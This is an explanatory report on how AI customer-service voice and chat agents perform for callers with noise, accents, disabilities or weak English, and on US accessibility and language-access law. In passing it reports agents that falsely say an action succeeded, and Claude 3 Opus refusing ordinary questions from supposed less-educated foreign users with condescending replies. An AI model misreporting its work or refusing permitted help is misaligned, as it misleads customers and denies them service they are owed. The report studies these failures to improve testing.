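Nine of the 14 systems completed fewer than 5% of the calls with a television on in the background. The researchers set the background sound at 0.3% of the energy of a reference level for speech, which a person taking the call would probably have found easy to ignore. Street noise at the same setting did no harm. The television caused problems because its sound included speech, and some agents answered the news programme or broke off their own replies when they heard it.

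Many people can't call from a quiet room. A man in a shared room in a care home may not control the television, and a woman with a small child in a one-room flat may need it on during the call. Someone who is hard of hearing may not notice it is on, and someone who can't walk easily may not be able to reach it. A human agent would ask the caller to turn it down or just follow the voice talking about the bill. When an AI agent responds to the newsreader on the television instead of the caller, she may not know what is going wrong, so she can't fix it by trying again.

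A relative who helps with the call creates a similar difficulty, because the agent must work out who is speaking and whose instructions to follow. *μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents that served two to seven people at once, in settings from travel to medical appointments. On tasks that involved changing records, the best agent satisfied every participant and respected everyone's privacy in 65% of sessions. Capable agents did worse with larger groups.

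The fall to 8.6% should concern a buyer more than the 38.7% in quiet conditions. Meyer and colleagues chose hard tasks, using trial runs to estimate which combinations of requests an agent was likely to fail. Their reference agent had completed 94 of 112 single requests in those trials. The difference between backgrounds is more reliable because each system faced much the same tasks in all four, though it also depends on the settings. The researchers built the connections to the 14 systems themselves and left noise reduction off in at least two, so a supplier's own set-up might do better. They work for Veris AI, which developed the simulation platform used in the tests and has a reason to emphasise how much agents need testing.

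The simulated caller, which could hear the agent but not see the account, judged 2,072 calls successful, but the agent had failed in 1,122 of them, or 54%. A company that surveyed those callers straight after the call would have recorded more than a thousand failures as successes. The agents transferred only 4.1% of calm callers and 7.6% of angry ones to a person, although 71% of all calls failed. The researchers had chosen tasks that the agent was supposed to handle alone, but an agent that can't finish a task should still hand it over.

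### Newer agents and easier tasks

Voice agents have improved quickly since the March results. The best score on these tasks rose from 30% for a model released in August 2025 to 67% for one released in April 2026, according to Sierra's *τ-voice*. Most of that rise came when xAI released a voice model that reasons before it speaks, which supports the view that too little reasoning caused much of the original gap.

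By December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* listed Phonic 1.1 at 82.8%, Google's Gemini 4 Live at 75.0%, OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 at 74.5% and xAI's Grok Voice 3.0 at 71.6%. The leading voice agent was close to the 85% that the text agent reached in the March study.

These scores are hard to compare with the older ones. Artificial Analysis labels them τ-Voice 2.0, a revised test with 150 tasks and only two caller voices, and warns against comparing the two versions. But two older models have exactly the same scores here as in *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, a report from May, so part of the list may still come from the original version. In either version, the overall score doesn't separate callers by accent, so it doesn't show whether the 11- and 18-point losses have shrunk.

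Results also vary with who runs the test. The xAI model that scored 67% in Sierra's test scored 52% when Artificial Analysis ran it, according to the same May report. That 15-point difference is larger than the gap between many competing products, so a lead of a few points on a leaderboard is a poor reason to choose one product over another.

Artificial Analysis has also tested voice agents with paid human callers. Its *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (August 2026) reported that agents completed between 74.6% and 94.7% of tasks such as booking a dental check-up or ordering pizza. Callers liked Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live best, but it completed the fewest tasks (74.6%). On some calls, it sounded as though it had done what the caller asked when the action had failed.

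Completion rates depend heavily on the difficulty of the task. In December, Gemini 3.8 Live completed 95% of the tasks with human callers but only 30% of the τ-Voice tasks. A company whose customers mostly book appointments can expect far better results than one whose customers dispute bills.

The human callers were screened and paid to finish. Artificial Analysis excludes any call in which the caller abandoned the task, to avoid blaming the agent for a caller who ignored her instructions. But a real customer giving up in frustration is one of the main failures a buyer needs to count, so the 95% is probably too optimistic for ordinary customers.

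### What simulated callers leave out

Ray and colleagues acknowledge that Sierra's simulated callers are more patient than real ones and remember everything they have said. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers in written chat with 451 people who played the customer in 165 of the τ-bench tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. People wrote short messages and left out details, while simulated customers volunteered order numbers. When things went wrong, people complained and simulated customers politely tried something else.

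Simulated customers can also make an agent look worse. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) found that an agent never completed the hardest retail tasks with simulated customers but completed about 31% of them with US participants. On moderately difficult tasks, it did worse with people. Changing the language model that played the customer also changed the same agent's success rate by up to 9 points.

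A strict database check can be wrong too. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people thought the agent had succeeded in 71% of the conversations that the check failed. Some of them probably believed an agent that wrongly said it had finished the task. In other cases the agent may have found an acceptable solution that the check didn't recognise, or the task may have contained a mistake. Sierra corrected some of the older tasks when it released *τ³-Bench* in March 2026. Test designers therefore need to read a sample of the failures before trusting the total.

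Tests with synthetic speech leave out still more of what happens on real calls. τ-Voice includes a voice that sounds like a woman in her eighties, but a language model supplies her words, so she never forgets why she called or takes a minute to find her card. The voice descriptions don't mention a stutter, slurred speech or hearing loss. The simulated caller also reads a transcript of the agent's speech instead of listening to it, so a mumbled amount can't mislead the caller. In τ-Multilingual, about 1.5% of the agents' utterances contained an audible error in a number, date or sum of money. A customer with poor hearing might write down the wrong payment date, and the test would still record a pass.

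Real recordings would remove some of these problems, but few tests use them. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026), a survey published in September, found that only one test of complete tasks with real speech let the agents carry out actions, and it used imitation company systems. That test, *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), uses recordings of people who hesitate, pause and change their minds mid-sentence. The recordings are useful for checking whether an agent acts too early, but prerecorded callers can't respond when the agent asks them to repeat something.

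τ-Voice and VAmoS also include no human agents doing the same tasks, so they can't be used to tell whether a voice agent is better or worse than the call centre it would replace. The 85% figure is for text agents, which are also software. An employee handling four requests under a complicated payment policy would make mistakes too, and might write down a spelled email address wrongly.

### A buyer's own test

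Buyers can use published scores to rule out weak products and to identify what to ask suppliers about, such as noise reduction, name order and identity checks. The scores can't predict how often a buyer's own customers will fail. For that, the buyer needs to test the agent with its own tasks, policies and account system, using a copy of the database so that mistakes do no harm.

*Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical way to test a whole voice agent. The same agent attempts the same task twice, once with the original recording and once with a degraded copy, and testers compare the results. In the paper's example, a customer asks for a parcel to go to 15 Oak Street and the agent hears 50. If the agent sends the parcel to the wrong address and then corrects the order, the call still fails because the agent took a wrong action first. Testers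 also count the extra turns the customer needed. This method isolates the effect of noise, but the customer's later replies should be degraded too, since she is still in the same room when she repeats her address.

The following callers and conditions would fill the main gaps in the published tests.

| Add to the test | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Older people, including some with hearing loss | Whether they catch a wrong number or amount when the agent reads it back |
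| People who stutter or have slurred speech | Interruptions and failed identity checks |
| Real speakers of each language and common accent among the customers | Names in the wrong order and misheard spellings |
| A television or another conversation in the room | Replies to the wrong voice |
| A relative helping over a speakerphone | Actions that the account holder didn't approve |
| Relay calls | The agent giving up while the operator types |
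| Two or three requests in one call | A request that the agent forgets or only claims to have completed |

The testers should be people with these characteristics, not actors or synthetic voices. Simulated callers are still useful for the hundreds of routine calls needed to compare products or check an update. Every task needs several attempts because the same agent often passes once and fails the next time. In the VAmoS study, the typical system passed some attempts and failed others on 45 of the 100 tasks, although the background also changed between attempts.

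Some of the same people should call the existing human line with the same problems, without staff knowing which calls are tests. The testers should then check the account to see whether the problem was solved, instead of asking the caller. If staff resolve 85% of one group's calls and the voice agent resolves 75%, it takes about 250 calls from that group to each service to detect the difference reliably, and more if each person calls several times. A company that can't afford this for every group can start with the groups that published tests give the most reason to worry about. If the gap for those groups is much larger, far fewer calls would be needed to detect it.

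## Testing written chat with different users

Written chat needs no speech recogniser and avoids background noise and interruptions, and text agents have usually completed more of the same tasks than voice agents. But to get her $45 back through chat, the customer has to find and use the chat window, describe the problem, get the AI agent to understand her, read the reply, and notice if it's wrong.

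Tests with simulated customers miss much of this. Other researchers have looked for it by keeping the question the same and varying who seems to be asking or how well that person writes.

### The same question from different people

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave 1,817 multiple-choice questions to three language models of that time. They placed a short biography of the supposed user before each question and compared the answers with those the model gave to the question alone. One biography describes Jimmy, a Texan who "didn't get much schoolin'". Another, written in broken English, describes Alexei, from a small Russian village.

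The table shows the share of correct answers to 1,000 school science questions in one of their tests.

| Supposed user | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 95.6% | 96.2% | 88.7% |
| Highly educated American | 94.1% | 95.4% | 67.4% |
| Less educated American | 91.7% | 96.2% | 74.3% |
| Highly educated Iranian | 94.8% | 96.0% | 77.0% |
| Less educated Iranian | 69.3% | 95.4% | 66.0% |

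Claude 3 Opus lost 26 points when the user was both Iranian and less educated, but less than 4 points when only one of these was true. GPT-4 barely changed. Llama 3 did worse with the highly educated American than with the less educated one, so something in the biographies other than schooling probably affected its answers. The wording of a biography also affected Claude, which got about 80% right with a different pair of biographies of less educated Iranians.

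The other 817 questions test whether a model repeats common misconceptions. In the main test, all three models were significantly less accurate on these questions for less educated users and for people who spoke English as a second language, and accuracy fell most for users in both groups.

Some of Claude's lost accuracy came from refusals. It declined to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography and 3.0% for less educated Americans. The other two models refused less than 2% of questions from any group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read Claude's refusals to less educated users and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of them. When asked when ovulation usually occurs, Claude told one such user that the question had nothing to do with his interests in fishing, cars and folk music, but answered correctly for everyone else.

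The users in this study were invented and were described to the models in generated biographies. Customers don't describe their home village when they ask for help with a router, and the researchers acknowledge that the biographies are caricatures, which may exaggerate the effect. All three models are also old, and the largest effect appeared in only one of them. The study is still a reason to think about what a company shows its AI agent, because a customer's record may include her date of birth, her nationality and notes from earlier calls.

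Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used real writing instead of biographies. They took 8,011 conversations that 1,396 people had held with chatbots and added the same new questions after each one. Some questions were about whether the user qualified for a US government benefit, and included every fact needed to decide. The two models tested often gave different answers to different groups. In some subject areas, answers to Black and white users, or to women and men, differed significantly on more than half of the questions.

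With thousands of conversations per question, however, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. Averaged over a subject area, the differences by gender and ethnicity would change a 50% chance of a given answer by only about two or three percentage points. Kearney and colleagues also measured whether answers were consistent, not whether they were correct, and the earlier conversations differed in topic as well as style. An AI agent that keeps a customer's old chats may therefore treat similar customers differently, but it isn't clear how many would get a wrong answer as a result.

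One remedy is to remove personal details that don't matter to the question. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) describes software that does this before the model answers. In its tests on a version of Llama 3, the model's stored facts stayed much the same whoever was asking, but its answers changed. A company can do part of this without new software by withholding details the AI agent doesn't need. To refund a router fee, for example, the agent needs the bill and the return record but not the customer's nationality. The company should keep details that help, such as the customer's preferred language.

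### The same request, written well and badly

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, studied the writing itself. They had a language model translate real chatbot requests from Chinese into English, with a chosen skill level from 1 to 4 for each of content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and capital letters). This produced 190,911 versions. They gave 5,000 of these to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and another model graded the replies.

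The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their replies, but they did copy weaknesses in content, organisation and vocabulary. A request with poorly ordered ideas tended to get a poorly ordered reply. Simpler vocabulary may suit a customer with limited English, but poor organisation helps no one, least of all someone who finds reading hard.

Spelling still matters, since mechanics and content had the largest effects on the overall quality of replies. A one-point rise in a skill went with a gain of 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. If the effect is the same at every level, someone at the lowest level of a skill would get a reply 0.12 to 0.42 points worse than someone at the highest. For comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher.

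The study has limits as evidence about customer service. Its tasks were ones such as drafting an email or editing a text, the weak English came from machine translation of Chinese, and the researchers looked only at the first reply. The grading model's scores agreed only moderately with those of two human graders. Part of the effect isn't bias, because content includes how fully writers explain what they want. A human clerk couldn't answer a vague letter well either, though he could write back and ask what the writer meant.

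The two studies describe different problems. Poole-Dayan and colleagues kept the question word for word and changed the user's biography, so the gaps they found come from how the model treated the user. Zhou and colleagues changed the writing and gave no information about the writer. The two problems aren't fully separated, since some of the biographies were in broken English. A customer with little schooling and limited English faces both, and neither study measured whether the effects add up. Removing personal details from the customer's record may narrow the gap between users, but when a request is unclear, the AI agent has to ask a question before it acts.

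### When wording changes medical advice

Medicine is a good field for studying the effects of poor writing, because doctors can say which answer is right and a wrong one can do serious harm. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) made small changes to patients' messages without changing the medical facts. They added typos or extra spaces, put everything in lower case, or made the language more dramatic. They then compared the advice of four models, including GPT-4, with that of clinicians.

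Typos alone raised the share of patients whom the models wrongly told to look after themselves at home by only 1.8 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for lower case and 5.9 for dramatic language. In a second test, the models had to diagnose a patient played by an AI agent in a longer conversation. Typos reduced diagnostic accuracy by 6.5 points and extra spaces reduced it by 9.1.

But in these conversations almost any change lowered scores about as much as spelling mistakes did. Adding exclamation marks lowered them by 7.6 points, and changing the patient's sex where it made no medical difference lowered them by 7.4. This may be because most of the cases came from a public collection of medical exam questions, which the models may have seen word for word in training, so any change made them less familiar. The study is good evidence that irrelevant changes easily worsened these models' answers,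 but weaker evidence that people who spell badly get worse advice than others.

Doctors may also react to the way a patient writes, but *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that language style changed the models' treatment recommendations more than clinicians'. So on this point human service seems to have been fairer, at least in medicine.

*Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) tested patients' accounts that differ in more than spelling. A model retold 1,000 exam cases in three ways: as a clinician would, as someone with money and work troubles would, and as someone who speaks of illness through family and tradition would. Three doctors read a sample of 300 retellings and found no missing or altered facts. Twelve open models answered 36.5% of questions wrongly in the clinician's version and 46.2% in the other two, an increase of 26%.

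One patient says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", where the clinical version has "no hallucinations". Of 11 models, 8 chose the correct disease when given the clinical version, but 8 diagnosed a form of dementia known for causing hallucinations when given the patient's version. A billing system could similarly misinterpret a customer who writes that she "never laid eyes on" a router.

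The patients' versions were also more than twice as long as the clinical ones, and most contained extra details, so the style of speech may not explain the whole gap. Singh and colleagues checked length and added details separately and found that neither explained the gap. Larger models made fewer errors, but the gap was no smaller, though the largest one tested was small by current standards.

Telling the models to ignore how the patient talks closed only 14% of the gap. Having the model first rewrite the patient's account as a clinical note and then answer from the note alone halved the gap and raised accuracy on the patients' versions by 3.9 points, although the rewriting sometimes added plausible details the patient had never mentioned.

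An AI customer service agent could use the same step and let the customer check the summary. Before acting, it would write something like "You sent the router back in March and want the $45 fee refunded. Is that right?" The customer could then correct any invented details, if the summary is short enough for her to read.

### Reading the reply and catching a mistake

A correct reply is useful only if the customer understands it, and length can make that harder. If an AI agent answers a billing question in 300 words, a fluent adult can read the answer in a little over a minute, but someone who reads 100 words a minute needs three. If the chat closes after two minutes without a message, the slower reader loses the conversation before she finishes the answer.

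The rest of the difficulty is the words themselves. Many companies use a readability formula to check them, such as Flesch Reading Ease, which Zhou and colleagues also applied to their models' replies:

**206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)**

Scores usually fall between 0 and 100, and higher scores mean easier text. "A credit adjustment reflecting the returned equipment will appear on your subsequent billing statement" scores about 29, which is difficult even for many people who finished school. "We got your router back. We will take the fee off your next bill" scores about 109. Both messages have 14 words and mean the same thing.

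A company can calculate this score for every reply and set a minimum, but the formula measures only length. "We will look into it" scores well but gives the customer no useful information. A reply in short words can also leave out something she needs, such as the date of the next bill, so a reply about money should end with the amount, the date, and anything she still has to do.

None of the studies above tested whether people understood the replies, and customers have little reason to doubt a confident message. The nearest evidence is from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, in which people often thought an AI agent had succeeded when the database check counted a failure.

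People who depend most on a tool can be the least able to notice its errors. In *The AI Quagmire*, Silverman, Whistler and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,070 disabled and 665 non-disabled Americans who used AI, on behalf of the American Foundation for the Blind. Among people who used AI to describe images, 56% of disabled users called the descriptions mostly accurate, compared with 46% of non-disabled users. For AI captions, the figures were 51% of disabled users and 59% of non-disabled users. Silverman and colleagues suggest that disabled people find it easier to detect errors in captions than in image descriptions, which someone who can't see the picture has no way to compare with it.

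One person used AI to read the label on a tube of skin medicine, and it gave the instruction to chew four tablets twice a day. That error was obvious, but a wrong payment date would not have been. Similarly, a chatbot's mistake about company policy would not be obvious to a customer who can't easily read the policy page.

After a test conversation, the company can ask each tester what will happen next, by when, and what she has to do herself, then compare her answers with the account. Nurses use a similar check when they ask patients to explain instructions in their own words. The check lets the company tell a wrong reply from a correct one that the customer misread, which need different fixes.

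### Operating the chat window

A blind customer usually moves around a website with a keyboard and a screen reader, hearing one item at a time. The keyboard focus is the point on the page where her next keystroke will take effect, and if it ends up in the wrong place, she can't use a mouse pointer to correct it. A chat window adds another problem because new text appears while she is elsewhere on the page.

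*Touching or Chatting* (2026) describes a chat window that researchers built for blind users and refined with a blind co-author. The window announces when the AI is working and reads out each reply as it arrives. A hidden label before each message says who wrote it, and headings let the user jump between messages. *A11yLTLNav* (2026), which covers websites in general, describes failures such as a notice that opens over the page while the focus stays on the blocked text behind it. Together, the two papers suggest the following requirements.

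| Moment in the chat | What the customer needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the chat | A text label on the button | She hears only "button" |
| Opening the window | The focus moves into it | She goes on reading the page behind it |
| Waiting for a reply | An announcement when the reply arrives | She hears nothing and has to go looking |
| Checking an earlier message | A heading and the speaker's name on each message | She has to listen from the top and guess who wrote what |
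| Asking for a person or leaving | Controls that work from the keyboard, and a return to her old place on the page | She gets stuck in the window or loses her place |
| Taking her time | No time limit, or a warning she hears and can respond to | The chat closes while she is still listening |

AI agents have made written chat harder to use with a screen reader. Many show a reply a few words at a time as the model produces it, so a screen reader may read out fragments or miss the end. *Designing AI for Real Users* (Puri and Dixon, 2026) mentions a fault in Microsoft's Windows Copilot that made screen readers announce only part of a response. The simplest solution is to have the screen reader announce the reply once, when it is complete.

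*Multi-Tool Analysis of User Interface & Accessibility in Deployed Web-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports critical accessibility faults, including unlabelled buttons and broken keyboard navigation, in over 80% of 106 chatbots audited on live websites. This is strong evidence that the faults are common, but it doesn't measure how often blind customers fail to get help, because auditing software inspects a page without attempting a task such as getting a refund. Some faults, such as a missing label on an ornamental button, may not stop anyone, and a screen reader can still read messages in a confusing order when the code has no faults. Testing whether the whole task works requires people who use screen readers.

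These faults are also among the cheapest in this field to fix. Labelling a button fixes it for every customer who uses the chat window, whereas a language model that handles Alexei poorly has to be retested with each new version. The obstacle is mostly deciding who is responsible. Puri and Dixon, who work for a testing company, write that retailers often buy chat software ready-made and seldom make accessibility a condition of the contract. Whatever the law requires, a buyer can ask the supplier, before signing, to demonstrate a complete refund using a screen reader and no mouse.

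Other disabled customers need some of the same things. Someone with a tremor may also rely on the keyboard, and someone with a memory problem needs the earlier messages to stay on the screen. Many deaf people grow up with a sign language and learn written English as a second language, so the findings about weaker English may apply to them too. A company that offers chat as its service for deaf customers shouldn't assume it suits them all.

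### What disabled users gain, and when they want a person

In the survey by Silverman and colleagues, 55% of blind and low-vision people who used AI for writing and taking notes found it extremely helpful, compared with 47% of sighted users. One participant who used a screen reader and often misspelled words relied on AI to correct them. Such a person could use AI to correct a complaint before sending it, which would remove some of the disadvantage that Zhou and colleagues measured. Another participant valued an AI tutor because it never grew impatient, as some call centre staff do.

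Disabled participants were also more likely to have met an accessibility barrier while learning to use AI (10%, compared with 4% of other participants). The usual causes were inaccessible videos, material that was too hard to understand, and training that required a mouse. These figures cover learning to use AI, not using company chat windows, so they can't be compared with the audit's 80%.

For technical support that involved no private information, 55% of all participants preferred a person and 38% a chatbot. When they would have to share private information such as an account number, 75% of disabled and 69% of non-disabled participants preferred a person. Most refund requests involve an account number. All participants already used AI, and 72% had at least a bachelor's degree, so unfamiliarity with the technology doesn't explain their answers. The question was about privacy, so the answers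 don't show which channel would solve the problem.

### A benchmark to leave out

The Canary's *Bank AI chatbots are failing disabled, immigrant and older users* (2026) reported a study of nine banks, insurers and payment firms in which 82.7% of chatbot conversations with vulnerable users failed badly. The study comes from Kindlee, which sells audits of financial chatbots and used the same figure to promote its service in *The Cost of Trust Edition* (2025). Neither account gives the rules for scoring a conversation.

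The study had 98 conversations, about 11 for each institution, which is far too few to rank Aviva's risk score of 8.50 above Western Union's 8.45. The 82.7% figure equals 81 out of 98, so it seems to cover every conversation, and there is no result for ordinary customers to compare it with. Wheelchair users had the highest failure rate, 89%, although using a wheelchair doesn't affect how a person reads or types. These chatbots may have failed nearly everybody, or the score may have depended on something else, such as the chatbots' answers about access to branches.

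Some of the individual failures are believable. Kindlee's founder says a chatbot told an elderly customer to log in to online banking after she had said she had no digital access. That case is worth adding to any company's tests, but the percentages shouldn't influence a decision.

### Testing with customers' own messages

A company can test its AI agent with old chat logs. It takes 200 customers' opening messages, removes names and account numbers, and has someone rewrite each one clearly without adding or dropping facts. The agent then handles both versions on a copy of the account system, and a tester checks whether the right change appears there.

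Suppose the agent succeeds only with the clear version in 15 pairs and only with the original in 5. It resolves 5 percentage points fewer of the original messages, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. The company should compare the gap across groups of writers it can identify, such as people who write in a second language. It should also give the original messages to its human chat staff. If they fail on the same ones, the problem is what the customers left out, and the AI agent does no worse on those messages than the people it would replace.

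Old chat logs include only customers who were willing to write. To include the others, the company has to ask some people who normally phone to type out their problem instead, and count those who give up before sending anything.

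## What accessibility and language-access law requires

A customer who can't use an AI agent may have a legal claim. Most of the relevant laws predate AI agents and don't mention them. They place duties on the company or public body that provides the service, and it can't escape those duties by replacing staff with software or by renting the software from a supplier. Its duties depend mainly on where its customers live, whether it is a public body, and whether it receives public money.

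### Phone calls under the Americans with Disabilities Act

Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 covers state and local government, and Title III covers businesses open to the public, such as shops, banks and private hospitals. Both must communicate effectively with disabled people and provide any aids this requires, such as captions or a sign language interpreter. They can refuse a measure that would fundamentally change the service or be an undue burden given their resources.

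In 2010 the US Department of Justice (DOJ) added a rule on phone menus to its ADA regulations. The current version, eCFR's *§ 35.161 Telecommunications*, requires any "automated-attendant system" that a public body uses to receive and direct calls, including interactive voice response (IVR), to provide "effective real-time communication" with people who use teletypewriters (TTYs) or relay services. DOJ's *28 CFR Part 36 Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* applies the same rule to businesses.

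A voice agent that answers calls and passes some of them to staff fits this description. One that handles every call to the end might not count as "receiving and directing" calls, but its owner would still have the general duty to communicate effectively.

Businesses have to respond to relay calls as they do to other calls, and they can't make the customer sign an authorisation form first, according to the National Association of the Deaf (NAD, 2020). Suppose a deaf customer calls a voice agent through a text relay service about a wrong $45 charge. After the operator announces the relay, half a minute may pass before the agent hears an answer. An agent that treats ten seconds of silence as an abandoned call will hang up, and one that checks for fraud may flag the call because a stranger is giving the customer's details. A voice agent therefore has to recognise the announcement, wait, and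 treat the operator's words as the customer's own.

Callers with speech disabilities also need time to speak. DOJ's *Effective Communication* guidance tells staff not to be embarrassed to ask someone to repeat a word, and it treats devices such as communication boards as ordinary ways to converse. A company would struggle to show that making its AI agent wait longer before deciding a caller has finished is an undue burden when the wait delays each reply by only a second or two.

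### Whether the ADA requires a person

Relay users had trouble with phone menus long before AI agents. DOJ's *Americans with Disabilities Act Technical Assistance Letters* (2001) includes a reply to the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, about the many complaints the FCC was still receiving. The chairman had listed four remedies: accessible menu equipment, a dedicated text line, a separate number that reaches a live operator, and an option to leave the menu and speak to one. DOJ answered that its regulations didn't require accessible menus and that it would propose new regulations, but the new rule took nine more years.

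During the Department of Justice's (DOJ) rulemaking, many commenters, including state agencies, asked it to require every automated phone system to let callers bypass the system and reach a person. DOJ acknowledged that automated systems often disconnected relay calls, but it considered a mandatory bypass inappropriate "at this time", noting that phone systems typically didn't offer one. It instead required any existing option to speak to a person to accept TTY and relay calls.

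This creates an odd incentive, because an organisation that removes the human option no longer has to make it accessible. Its automated system must still be accessible, though, so if a voice agent can't understand a man with severely slurred speech, the organisation owes him another effective way to communicate. That could be a chat window, but if he also can't type, it would probably have to be a person. The ADA doesn't give customers a general right to a human agent, but providing one may sometimes be the only way to comply.

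Public bodies, unlike businesses, must give "primary consideration" to the aid that a disabled person asks for. They must honour the request unless another effective means exists or the request would be too burdensome. If a claimant asks to deal with a person, a benefits office could instead offer a chat that she can use equally well, but not one that doesn't work with her screen reader.

No court appears to have decided how these rules apply to an AI voice agent, but courts have heard cases about older phone systems. In *Rendon v. Valleycrest Productions* (2002), would-be contestants on the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire* had to answer recorded questions by pressing keys on a phone. The people who sued were deaf or could not move their fingers quickly. A federal appeals court allowed the case to go ahead, reasoning that the phone line could unlawfully screen disabled people out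 of a contest held in a studio. Because the studio mattered to the ruling, the case is less useful against a company with no premises.

According to DOJ, the bank Wells Fargo refused relay calls and sent deaf customers to a TTY line that asked them to leave messages, which nobody answered. In 2011 the bank agreed to pay up to $16 million in compensation. Human service can also break the law. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Missouri's food assistance agency had violated the ADA and federal food assistance law, after applicants who needed a phone interview couldn't get through to the state's call centre.

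### Chat windows and websites

The ADA had no technical standard for websites until 2024, when DOJ adopted one for state and local government. The standard is version 2.1 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) at level AA, the middle of three levels. WCAG is a list of testable criteria written by the World Wide Web Consortium, an international standards body. At level AA, every control in a chat window must work from the keyboard and have a name that a screen reader can announce. The screen reader must be able to report a new message without moving the user's place on the page. Customers must usually be able to turn off or extend a time limit. A payment must be reversible, checked for errors or open to confirmation before it goes through.

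Meeting these criteria would fix most of the problems blind customers have with chat windows. The criteria don't cover whether the answers are correct, and they don't require a human agent.

The rule covers whatever a public body provides "directly or through contractual, licensing, or other arrangements", so a city is responsible for a chat window it rents from a supplier. However, four days before the first deadline, DOJ's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) moved the dates back by about a year. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) did the same in its own *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) for the organisations it funds, which have to meet similar requirements under section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2026) set out HHS's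 new dates.

| Organisation | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| State or local government serving 50,000 people or more | 24 April 2026 | 26 April 2027 |
| Smaller governments and special districts | 26 April 2027 | 26 April 2028 |
| Recipients of HHS money with 15 or more employees | 11 May 2026 | 11 May 2027 |
| Recipients of HHS money with fewer than 15 employees | 10 May 2027 | 10 May 2028 |

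DOJ said it had overestimated the staff and technology available to public bodies, and that those that missed the deadline would face lawsuits. Colleges and school districts had asked for more time. Accessibility organisations replied that the rule followed 14 years of consultation and that a delay would shut disabled people out for longer. The accessibility organisations have the better argument about new software, since a city buying a chat window in 2026 can refuse one that doesn't meet the standard. The case for delay is stronger for a college with thousands of old mathematics handouts.

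DOJ made the change before asking for comments, which it then accepted until June 2026, so it could still change the dates again. In July it published *State and Local Governments* (2026), a guide to the first steps towards compliance. Sims (2026), in *Extended ADA Title II deadline demands a focus on procurement*, argues that the timeline is tight despite the extension. A public body that signs a three-year contract for an AI agent now will still be using it when the deadline arrives, so the contract should require WCAG 2.1 AA. The general duty to communicate effectively already applies.

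The HHS regulation under section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, reproduced by CustomsMobile, has the same rule on automated phone systems as the ADA, so a Medicaid insurer's voice agent already has to accept relay calls. The ADA doesn't cover federal agencies such as the Social Security Administration, but they have to follow section 504 and section 508, which requires the technology they use to be accessible.

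Private businesses still have no federal web accessibility standard because DOJ's plans for one are "paused indefinitely" (Palamountain, 2026), but customers can sue them over inaccessible websites. CX Network's *How accessible is CX in 2026* (2026) counts more than 4,600 such US cases in 2023 and over 5,000 in 2025. Of the 2023 cases, 82% involved online shops, and a quarter of the companies had faced such a suit before. Businesses that had added an accessibility widget without otherwise changing their sites still got sued. Federal law lets these customers win a court order and their lawyers' fees but not damages, and courts disagree about whether it covers businesses with no physical premises.

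Guillermo Robles, a blind man, couldn't order from Domino's Pizza's website or app with his screen reader. The company pointed to its phone line, but Robles had twice waited more than 45 minutes on it, and in 2021 a federal judge in California found that it wasn't an acceptable substitute. A company that plans to send disabled customers to staff when its chat fails them would therefore be unwise to leave them in a long queue.

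### Phone companies and relay operators

Section 255 of the Communications Act requires phone companies and equipment makers to make their services and equipment accessible if this is "readily achievable", meaning possible without much difficulty or expense. The FCC extended this requirement to voicemail and interactive menus in 1999. The ADA matters much more to a bank or retailer that merely uses a phone menu, because it isn't a phone company.

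FCC rules also require a relay operator who reaches a recording or a menu to alert the deaf caller, keep a copy of the recorded message during the call, and not charge for repeat calls needed to get through. These rules suit a recording that is the same every time, but a voice agent may phrase its question differently on the second call, so repeat calls are less useful.

Newer rules on text messaging apply to messages between individuals, so they seem to exclude a customer's conversation with an AI agent. Overall, the Communications Act makes it easier for customers to place a call but does little to ensure that they can use the system that answers it.

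### Language access in the United States

Deaf customers have rights against almost any US business, but customers with limited English proficiency generally have rights only against organisations that receive public money. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, and regulators long treated a failure to help people with limited English as national origin discrimination. A phone company that receives no federal money can launch an English-only voice agent without breaking federal law.

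Some states go further. California, for example, requires a business that negotiates certain contracts mainly in Spanish, Chinese, Tagalog, Vietnamese or Korean to give the customer a translated copy. A multilingual AI customer service agent that also makes sales could trigger this duty without anyone at the company noticing.

The firmest language rule is in health care. *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* (Youdelman and de Kervor, 2025) explains that Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010 covers virtually every organisation in the US health system. Under eCFR's *§ 92.201 Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, language help must be free, accurate and timely. When a patient needs an interpreter, the organisation must offer a qualified one, and it can't ask her to bring her own or rely on her child except briefly in an emergency. A qualified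 human translator must review any machine translation of text that is critical to her rights or benefits, or where accuracy is essential.

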